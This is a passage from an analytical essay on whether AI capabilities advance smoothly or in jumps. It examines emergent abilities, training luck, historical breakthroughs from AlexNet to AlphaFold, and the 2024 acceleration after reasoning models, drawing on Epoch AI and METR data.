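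Du and colleagues tried continuous scores on two of the four tests, MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, but this did not mean that the models knew any answers. They had only become less confident in wrong ones, and none beat 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability, until the threshold.

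This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every case. But Du and colleagues found a change in slope, since scores climbed gradually after the threshold. The other two tests were a set of mathematical word problems and its Chinese translation, so the four tests represent only two kinds of task. That makes their common threshold less striking than it would be for four unrelated skills.

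The threshold on MMLU may exist because a model has to learn how multiple-choice questions work before it can show what it knows. That could also help explain why UnifiedQA did so well for its size. But it can't be the whole explanation, because one of the eight tests that improved from the start was also a multiple-choice exam. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU differs because it is harder, since it requires outside knowledge, while the other exam supplies a passage containing the answers.

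### Sudden learning inside a model

Skills can also appear suddenly while a single model trains. In grokking, which Power and colleagues described, a small network first memorizes its training examples and does no better than chance on new ones. After a long period of further training with no apparent progress, it starts getting the new ones right too.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues linked a similarly abrupt improvement in language models' use of earlier text to what they called induction heads. These are attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to draw on. An induction head finds the last place where the current token appeared and copies what came next. After reading "Marie Curie" once, a model with such a head can complete the name the next time it sees "Marie".

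Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied these transitions in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten models of each size that differed only in their random starting values. In one task, the model was given the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and had to predict the next 9. The probability the model assigned to the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two saved copies at most 1,000 training steps apart, in a run of 143,000 steps. Since probability is a continuous score, strict right-or-wrong scoring cannot have caused the jump.

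The researchers then took the saved copy from just before the jump and replaced the patterns of as many as 16 attention heads with the ones those heads would soon learn. This change alone produced most of the skill. The task needed at least two kinds of head, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies. This is a small, real example of Yudkowsky's claim that a method with most of its parts can be nearly useless.

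However, this example is very narrow. Each measurement used a single prompt, and the skill emerged at slightly different times for different prompts. The transition also took under 1 percent of training. Users of a finished model would never see it, and developers would see it only if they were testing for that skill.

### Luck in training

Baherwani and colleagues also found that otherwise identical models learned the same skill at very different times, and some small ones never learned it. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the digit task, and larger models usually learned it sooner.

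Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that chance variation between training runs explains many apparent jumps in ability. They trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, models either mostly succeeded or mostly failed, with few in between. The share that mostly succeeded rose gradually with size.

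Suppose that five successive model sizes have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent chance of learning a skill, and that a model scores 90 if it learns the skill and 0 if it doesn't. Across many models of each size, the average scores would be 9, 27, 45, 63 and 81. But a company that trains only one model of each size might see 0, 0, 0, 90 and 90. It would conclude that the fourth size had crossed a threshold, although the chance of learning the skill rose by the same 20 percentage points at every step. With different luck, the second model might succeed and the third fail.

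The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, which counts against the view that better measurement makes all jumps disappear. They found the same split on MMLU. They made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, reset the last layers of each, and trained them further on data that was 10 percent MMLU questions. Some copies never learned to give valid multiple-choice answers. The others did, and scored at or above chance. A model three times the size learned the format every time. The ordinary training loss showed no split.

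There was also one truly abrupt change in the addition task. No model succeeded below a minimum size, and some succeeded as soon as models had three layers. This happened at much smaller sizes than the one at which most models succeeded. A skill can therefore become possible well before models reach the size at which people notice it.

These experiments used small or partly reset models because training hundreds of large ones would cost too much. If the pattern holds for frontier models, outsiders can learn little from a single release about whether a skill had a threshold. Luck should also matter less for any given skill as models grow, because larger models learn it more reliably.

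### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

A model can learn individual skills suddenly while its training loss falls smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks, and that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. If the frequencies with which skills are useful follow a power law, the total loss also follows a smooth power law, as developers observe.

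In a simple example, the most useful skill accounts for 1/2 of the loss that training can remove, the next for 1/6, the next for 1/12, and the kth for 1/(k(k + 1)). After a model has learned the n most useful skills, 1/(n + 1) of that loss remains, which is 10 percent after 9 skills, 1 percent after 99 and 0.1 percent after 999. On a graph of remaining loss against number of skills, with logarithmic axes, the points lie almost on a straight line.

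Learning the hundredth skill removes only about 1 percent of the remaining loss, but a test that requires only that skill would go from complete failure to complete success. The loss curve would look smooth even though it consists entirely of jumps.

Baherwani and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial task made up of 16 separate rules. Its total loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the model learned a rule. With thousands of rules of different importance, the drops would be too small to see.

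Michaud and colleagues confirmed their prediction on artificial data. For real language models they found only tentative support, with skill frequencies that roughly fit the observed curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that their model predicts the benefit of more parameters well but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, which fits published results better in this respect but also assumes that skills come in separate chunks. The idea that many small jumps add up to a smooth curve does not depend on which model is right.

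### Can developers see an ability coming?

If fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) can bring out a skill in a smaller model, it might also help predict when larger models will gain that skill without fine-tuning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the points at which the skill appeared. They tried this on four standard tests, including MMLU, on which larger models had already shown emergence. In some cases, they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the skill.

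This warning is useful but short. The full GPT-3 used about 13 times as much computation as the next-largest version, so a fourfold range would not have reached it. If developers triple their training computation every year, a fourfold increase takes about 15 months. The method also requires a test for the skill, so it cannot detect an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

Because luck can affect whether a model learns a skill, Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the chance that it does and how well it performs if so. A developer about to train one very expensive model would then get a probability rather than a yes or no. Researchers still disagree about whether emergence is sudden at all, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Most of this research concerns skills that models learn by predicting text, so it may not apply to skills that current models gain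 through reinforcement learning.

### From one skill to general capability

The smoothness of training loss is weak evidence for continuity on its own, though people who expect continuity sometimes cite it. Loss mostly reflects skills that help predict a lot of text. A skill that matters greatly to people, such as finding security flaws in software, may come up so rarely in the training data that learning it hardly changes the loss. Developers could therefore predict their next model's loss very accurately and still be surprised by what it can do.

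The opposite inference, from a sudden skill to a sudden takeoff, is even weaker. If a new skill raises a model's score on one of 40 benchmarks from 0 to 100 percent, its average score rises by 2.5 points. General capability would jump only if many important skills arrived together. Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that there was no evidence that larger models were "greater than the sum of [their] parts".

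Skills could arrive together if they all depended on the same missing component. The shared threshold that Du and colleagues found suggests that this can happen. Induction heads suggest it too, since many tasks require a model to use earlier text. But in Wei and colleagues' list, the highest threshold, for the test of word meanings, is about 28,000 times the lowest in training computation, for a method of adding eight-digit numbers. And when several tests did share a threshold, scores rose gradually after it.

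The discontinuity view would gain support if a larger model improved on many unrelated tests, measured with continuous scores, by far more than results from smaller models of closely spaced sizes had suggested. Researchers would need to repeat the training to rule out luck, and the new model would have to beat the best earlier system of any kind, which GPT-3 did not do on MMLU. The result would be especially worrying if the tests covered the main skills involved in AI research. The continuity view would gain support if developers published forecasts of specific new abilities before training much larger models, and the forecasts kept coming true over gaps in size as wide as the one between the two largest versions of GPT-3.

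## Did AI progress break its trends between ImageNet and AlphaFold?

A jump at the frontier has to beat every earlier system, so GPT-3's wide margin over its own smaller versions is not enough to count as one. The usual candidates for such a jump date from 2012 to 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky's preferred examples include DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold, while Christiano prefers chess programs, which improved gradually. The size of each jump depends heavily on the measure and on how long people had been keeping records.

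### AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. Starting in 2010, programs competed in a yearly contest to sort its images into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per image. The error rate is the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong.

| Year | Best error rate | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
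| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |

AlexNet was a neural network from the University of Toronto. The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2 percent, according to AI Museum, so without AlexNet the record would not have moved that year. (AI Museum gives AlexNet's own rate as 15.3 percent, which is the result for a version that also learned from extra images.)

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was three, four or six years ahead of the trend, depending on how progress is measured. The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between the first two ImageNet contests, and AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 the next year. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken 3.9 years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead. But AI Impacts expects that cutting the error rate from 50 percent to 49 is easier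 than cutting it from 2 percent to 1. It therefore also used the logarithm of the error rate, which gives four years, and the reciprocal, which gives six.

All three figures depend on a trend line through two points. The three-year jump would have been about a year and a half if the 2011 winner had scored one percentage point better, and more than six years if it had scored one point worse.

The later ImageNet contests look more like a slope change. The error rate fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015 than in 2012, AlexNet's year, and by 2015 it was below the 5.1 percent of a careful human annotator. In percentage points, the 2012 drop is still the largest.

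Image recognition had already received attention before AlexNet. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* mentions Pascal VOC, a similar contest that ran from 2005, and LeNet, a pioneering network from 1998. But few researchers had trained large neural networks on so many images, and training AlexNet took only two gaming graphics cards and about a week. Its approach spread quickly. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) describes deep learning as a clear discontinuity in image and speech recognition, but reports that in language it generally did no better than the existing trend.

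### Computer chess

Chess has a much longer record. Players and programs have Elo ratings, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75 percent of the time. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play one another on standard hardware. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the best program on the association's list gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018.

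IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, isn't on this curve because it ran on custom hardware and so was never on the Swedish list. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the top program on the list passed the highest human rating only in 2006.

The one notable jump came soon afterward. AI Impacts dates it to 2007 in its review of arguments about AGI and estimates it at a little over five years of progress, but its chess study dates it to 2008 and estimates four years. Better hardware was part of the cause. In 2008 the association moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points, or about 2.4 years of progress at the old rate.

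Deep Rybka 3 was also a real advance, since ratings on two other lists jumped at about the same time without a change in hardware. But the jump did not lead to faster progress. Grace found no clear progress in the following five years, which was long enough for the old trend to catch up.

### AlphaGo

Records for Go are worse. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning that early ratings are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments. As far as Grace could tell, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a free move at the start of the game, and roughly offsets a difference of one amateur rank. Progress was uneven, though. In a yearly challenge against strong young players, the head start that programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point did not fall for three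 years.

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reported that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. Like earlier programs, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations and played many of them out quickly to the end. It added one neural network that suggested promising moves and another that estimated who was winning.

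DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports ratings for four versions. The table below compares them with Crazy Stone, the strongest commercial program in the 2015 tests. Silver and Huang's team equated 230 Elo points with one amateur rank, or stone, so at the earlier rate of one stone a year, 230 points represents a year of progress.

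| Program | Date | Elo | Hardware while playing | Gain, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | 32 ordinary processors | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics chips | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | 4.9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | 1.4 |

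(TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.) The gains add up to about 14 years of progress at the old rate in two years, so by late 2017 Go programs were about 12 years ahead of their old trend. That passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but no single version passed it. With four large gains in a row, the record looks like a jump followed by a much steeper slope.

Hardware explains part of the first gain. In a separate test with two seconds per move, AlphaGo's rating was 2,890 on a machine with eight graphics chips, 2,738 with two, and 2,181 with one. With one chip, it was only about one stone stronger than Crazy Stone. Hardware can't explain the later gains in the same way, because later versions played on fewer chips. But DeepMind trained them for much longer, and AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days.

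Partial versions of AlphaGo were also useful, which counts against the idea that a method missing one of its parts is worth little. The complete program combined a network that suggests moves, a network that judges positions, and quick playouts, and it rated 2,890. It rated 2,416 without the network that judges positions and 2,177 without the playouts. Either partial version would have beaten every earlier program. Outsiders saw a larger jump partly because DeepMind did not release these partial versions.

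### The argument over AlphaGo

In their 2021 debate, Christiano told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump AlphaGo made. He said rapid progress was possible because people had invested extremely little in Go. Grace's 2013 report supports him. It lists Crazy Stone and eight other programs by individuals or pairs, and five more by university groups. By contrast, DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, and training the networks took 50 graphics chips for about a month.

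Christiano also argued that the first AlphaGo was close to the trend. By his estimate, the best programs of 2012 played at amateur rank 4 or 5, and AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger about four years later. He attributed one of those stones to more computing power during play. The table above shows a bigger jump because it starts from a 2015 program, and Go programs improved more slowly than usual between 2012 and 2015.

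Yudkowsky doubted the choice of unit. He suspected that someone had looked back for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable, and he asked what the chess curve would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. He also complained more generally that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industry and some measure that happen to be smooth.

Christiano answered that his graph of Go progress predated AlphaGo, and that he used "stone" only to mean a fixed number of Elo points. But when he redid the calculation in Elo for DeepMind's best program, his estimate rose from about five years ahead of trend to between seven and nine, then to about ten. He conceded that ten was "just a lot bigger than 5". The low-investment explanation is meant to explain a large jump, so it does not depend on which figure is right.

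Earlier in the debate, Christiano had asked how neural networks had affected the trend in computer chess. He argued that if they were a leap in game-playing technology, they should also have produced a leap in chess, where people had already invested heavily. Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind's programs might have caused a jump in chess, but he had no strong opinion and pointed out that DeepMind was aiming for generality rather than raw strength.

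The chess results support Christiano's view. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, or two years of progress at the old rate.

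Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a gain of more than 80 Elo points, which is less than two years of progress. When the developers removed the old handcrafted method in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. This large gap built up over three years.

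### One method, three games

AlphaZero allows a nearly controlled comparison, because DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8, a lead of about 400 Elo points. Its lead in chess, which Silver and Hubert's team call the most studied game in the history of AI, was only a quarter as large. The comparison is imperfect because strong chess programs often draw, and draws narrow the gap in ratings.

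AlphaZero may have been a bigger leap in generality than in strength. Earlier champion programs relied on rules and search methods that experts had tuned for one game, whereas AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and surpassed Stockfish after four hours of training. That training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

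AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether anyone had put much effort into playing several games with one system before AlphaZero. If few people had tried, a large jump on that measure would be weak evidence about progress on measures that many people work on.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's language models are harder to classify because people disagree about what to measure. GPT-3, from 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, from 2019, but training loss did not break from its trend. In the GPT-3 team's fit, a hundredfold increase in training computation lowers the loss by about 20 percent, and GPT-3's loss was close to the fitted curve.

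Results differ on LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to guess the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 63.2 percent right in February 2019, and a Microsoft model reached 68.0 percent a year later. In May 2020 GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent, or 86.4 percent when its prompt included a few worked examples. At the previous year's pace, the lower score was about 1.5 years ahead of trend and the higher one about 3.5 years. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on how the model is prompted, and the earlier trend is again a line through two points.

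Yudkowsky asked Christiano how he would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any such measure would capture the change in quality that many people felt. Christiano replied that it was a lot of progress, but that a hundredfold increase in spending is also a lot. Progress that comes from more spending is easier to foresee than progress that depends on an insight, provided that someone is watching the budgets. GPT-3 still surprised people who had expected it to cost about as much as GPT-2.

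Yudkowsky also thought that GPT-3 had few applications. He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations but has almost no economic value. Later models built on the same approach gained hundreds of millions of users, so GPT-3 was an early, weak version of something valuable, as one would expect on Christiano's view.

### AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, research groups predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect how much of the chain the prediction puts in nearly the right place.

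The hardest category covers proteins with no similar known structure. For about a decade, the best group's median score there had stayed at roughly 40 or below. In 2018 DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached 58.9, while the next group scored 52.5. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 there and 92.4 across all proteins. Predictions that score above about 90 are comparable in accuracy to experimental results.

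The first AlphaFold was only about one year ahead of the runner-up, at the runner-up's pace of progress. The runner-up had also gained about 12 points in two years, and both groups used deep learning to estimate distances between parts of the protein chain.

AlphaFold 2 could be a small jump or a very large one, depending on the trend it is compared with. It gained 28 points in two years, after a gain of about 19 in the previous two. Compared with that recent pace, it was only about one year ahead of trend. Measured by the proportional drop in the shortfall from 100, which went from 60 to 41 and then to 13, it was about four years ahead. If the trend includes the flat decade, it was well over ten years ahead.

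Unlike Go, protein folding had attracted dozens of research groups for a quarter of a century, and biologists considered it a major unsolved problem. But most of those groups were small academic laboratories without a company's engineers or computing budget. DeepMind said that training AlphaFold 2 took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips running for a few weeks, which is modest for industry but more than many academic groups could easily get. In 2021, after seeing that the problem was solvable, a group at the University of Washington built a program that nearly matched AlphaFold 2.

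### Effort and breadth

Taken together, the cases give moderate support to the idea that jumps are larger where people have invested less.

| Advance | Years ahead of trend | Earlier record | Earlier effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3 to 6 | Two contests | Many academic teams, few with large neural networks |
| Deep Rybka 3 (chess) | 4 to 5, partly from new test hardware | More than 20 years | Decades of work by many developers |
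| AlphaGo series | About 12, over two years | About 30 years, often poor | Individuals, pairs and university groups |
| GPT-3 | 1.5 to 3.5 on one test | About one year | A few companies with small budgets |
| AlphaFold 2 | 1 to well over 10 | 13 contests | Dozens of mostly academic groups |

The best evidence is the contrast between chess and Go. Similar methods produced a small gain in chess, which was heavily studied, and an enormous one in Go, which was neglected. AlphaFold fits less well, because dozens of groups were competing in its field, which was neglected only in comparison with industry. It is also easy to call a field neglected after someone has made a breakthrough in it. Go is less open to that objection, because Grace had recorded who was building the programs two years before AlphaGo.

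These cases can't show how often jumps happen, because people remember them for being surprising. They also don't establish what happens when researchers in a well-funded field neglect a method. Image recognition researchers had neglected neural networks before 2012, and AlexNet's jump happened even though many teams were competing.

None of these advances clearly moved general capability far above its trend. AlphaGo could only play Go, and AlphaFold 2 did not make other AI systems better at writing or mathematics. Some techniques did spread. AlphaGo Zero, for example, gained more than 600 Elo points from residual networks, a design that had won the ImageNet contest in 2015. But each new use took further work, and the benefits reached different fields in different years.

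GPT-3 came closest to a general advance because a single model improved at many tasks without separate training for each. But its gains were uneven, and it did not get the top score on MMLU. A jump in one domain could still matter for takeoff if that domain were AI research, but none of these systems did AI research.

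## Did reasoning models break the trend in 2024?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. Their release is a better candidate than GPT-3 for a break in general capability. The best scores on some broad measures of AI ability have risen about twice as fast since then.

### What changed with o1

In addition to the usual training in text prediction, OpenAI gave o1 a lot of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. This requires only a known answer for each mathematics problem or a set of tests for each programming problem, so nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy.

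A reasoning model is trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. It can split a problem into parts, try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Language models do roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer takes about 100 times as much computation as writing the answer alone. Developers could now get better answers by using more computation for each one, as well as by training larger models.

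Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) note in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that step-by-step reasoning had been popular for some time, but explicit training for it began with o1. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), reinforcement learning, written reasoning and extra computation per answer all grew over the same few months. Trends in test scores therefore can't show how much each contributed.

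### How big the break was

Epoch AI has looked for a break in its capabilities index, the ECI, in three analyses. In one, which covers December 2021 to December 2025, it took the best score at each date and fitted two connected straight lines, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. In the best fit, the best score rises 8.3 points a year until April 8, 2024, and 15.5 points a year after that. The plausible ranges are 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it. Epoch AI did not test in this analysis whether a smoothly accelerating curve would fit just as well.

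Epoch AI later analyzed reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, using data up to September 1, 2026. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 a year.

The two estimates of the slower pace differ partly because they start at different times. The 8-point estimate includes large gains in early 2022. The 6-point estimate starts with GPT-4, after which the top score hardly rose for a year. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-4.

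The April date is harder to explain because it comes five months before o1, and even the latest date in its 90 percent range, August 19, is too early. But the method allowed the trend to change slope without allowing it to jump. If reasoning models started out above the old line, a fit that forces the lines to meet will put the change in slope too early. In the later analysis, the reasoning line, extended backward, crosses the other line in February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out.

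The dating of one model may also have contributed. The earlier data set lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 with a score of 132.3. The newer one lists the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. Dating about five points of progress to May instead of September would make the acceleration seem to start in the spring.

When o1-preview and o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. This jump was equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. It wasn't obvious at first, because the better of the two models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, within the 90 percent range that Epoch AI calculates for a new non-reasoning record at that date. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December, clearly above that range and about 1.3 years ahead of the old line.

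The change in slope has mattered more than the jump. By June 2026 the record was 162.5, while the trend line for non-reasoning models would have reached only about 144. The gap equals about three years of progress at 6 points a year.

### Eight curves compared

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* used a stricter test, comparing eight kinds of curve: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with a break that the computer could place anywhere, and five curves that accelerate smoothly. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date.

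A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI used cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and checked the predictions against later models. Then it added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the check. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index that combines several mathematics tests. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for a jump.

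Cross-validation does not show that anyone could have forecast this break, even though it imitates forecasting. Epoch AI separated reasoning models from other models after reasoning models had proved important. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second trend line to.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models in this test write machine-learning code, with five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted their scores best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a real break.

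Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hard on both, and programs can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check. In tests in November 2026, METR found that models were weaker at such work. For example, Newsroom America reports that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But that result measures ability at one moment, and models could still be improving faster than before.

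### The time horizon before and after

METR's data did not show a clear break at first. The March 2025 version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that growth since 2023 was within 11 percent of the rate since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and increased their number from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). The table shows how many days the time horizon took to double.

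| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Some of the faster growth comes from the new tasks, which lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. But horizons on the original tasks have also doubled faster since 2024. Epoch AI dates the break in this series to October 2024 and estimates a 40 percent acceleration, less than half of what it found in the ECI.

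On this measure, o1-preview barely stood out, with a horizon of 22 minutes compared with 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes in October. The full o1 reached 39 minutes in December, and its successor o3 reached 91 in April 2025. If there was a jump, it came with o3, but the errors on each figure are too large to be sure.

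The time horizons of models in this period were also rising from 2 to 30 minutes, a range where a longer horizon means little extra ability. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether this affected the trend by estimating each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their estimates followed METR's trend almost exactly, so the trend does not depend on how hard tasks in that range are.

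The latest estimates are less reliable because models can now do nearly all the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. METR's revised task set included 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The data are therefore weakest at the long horizons that would show whether the faster pace has lasted. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update, which used longer tasks, found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

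### A moderate speed-up where a leap seemed possible

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had found the arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025 reasonably compelling. He thought horizons might reach eight hours by August if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and much larger training runs worked well. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that developers had done much of this scaling without any very large jumps.

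Greenblatt estimated that horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days historically. He thought the data might also fit a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by progress at close to the old rate. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to 15 percent. He wrote that most scenarios in which this happened before 2028 now seemed to need a trend-breaking breakthrough.

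His assessment is useful evidence because he had taken the possibility of a leap seriously. It supports a change in the rate of progress rather than a large jump, though it covers less than a year of reasoning models. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days from then on. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of three and a half hours on the revised tasks, that rate gives about seven and a half hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the estimate is uncertain enough that his forecast may have been right.

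### A temporary boost?

Reasoning might have raised capability without permanently speeding up progress. Ge and colleagues treat a model's time horizon as the base model's ability, before any reasoning training, multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Both factors follow S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. If the base model levels off at 30 minutes while reasoning multiplies its horizon by 2, then 4, then 5, the horizon goes from 60 minutes to 120 and then 150, so growth that looked exponential is already slowing.

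In one fit to METR's data, the base model's growth began to slow in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning then became the main source of progress, but its growth would start to slow in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off unless there is another breakthrough.

Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative to METR's trend, not a firm forecast. They used only 15 models and judged the fit on the same data they used to make it. They also measured errors in minutes, so the newest models, with horizons of hours, count far more than early ones with horizons of seconds. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

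A simpler version of the argument has already failed. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons and found that it was steepest in June 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour and a half to two hours. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point, so the ceiling should have been three to four hours. Even the low end of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is above that.

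The two-curve version is harder to test because almost any continued growth can be made to fit it unless people agree beforehand on what counts as a breakthrough. METR's November update reported continued exponential gains where the model predicts a plateau. But Ge and colleagues allow for new breakthroughs, and AI's growing role in AI research might count as one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a separate, roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025.

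*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, also predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning can't keep growing so quickly once it takes up a large share of developers' computing power. If horizons double every three and a half months instead of every seven months for two years, they end up about ten times longer than they would have been, equivalent to about two extra years of ordinary progress by the post's estimate. The old rate would then return, but the extra progress would remain.

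### One break, two interpretations

People who expect continuity can point out how quickly OpenAI's rivals caught up. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI in January 2025, higher than either of OpenAI's September models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8 in February. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record at the end of March, six and a half months after o1-preview appeared.

Progress after the break has also been regular. Each of the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026 was within 2.2 points (about two months of progress at the new rate) of a single straight line. The first reasoning models were weak enough that people could test and use them before much stronger ones arrived. This is what Christiano would expect of a powerful new method.

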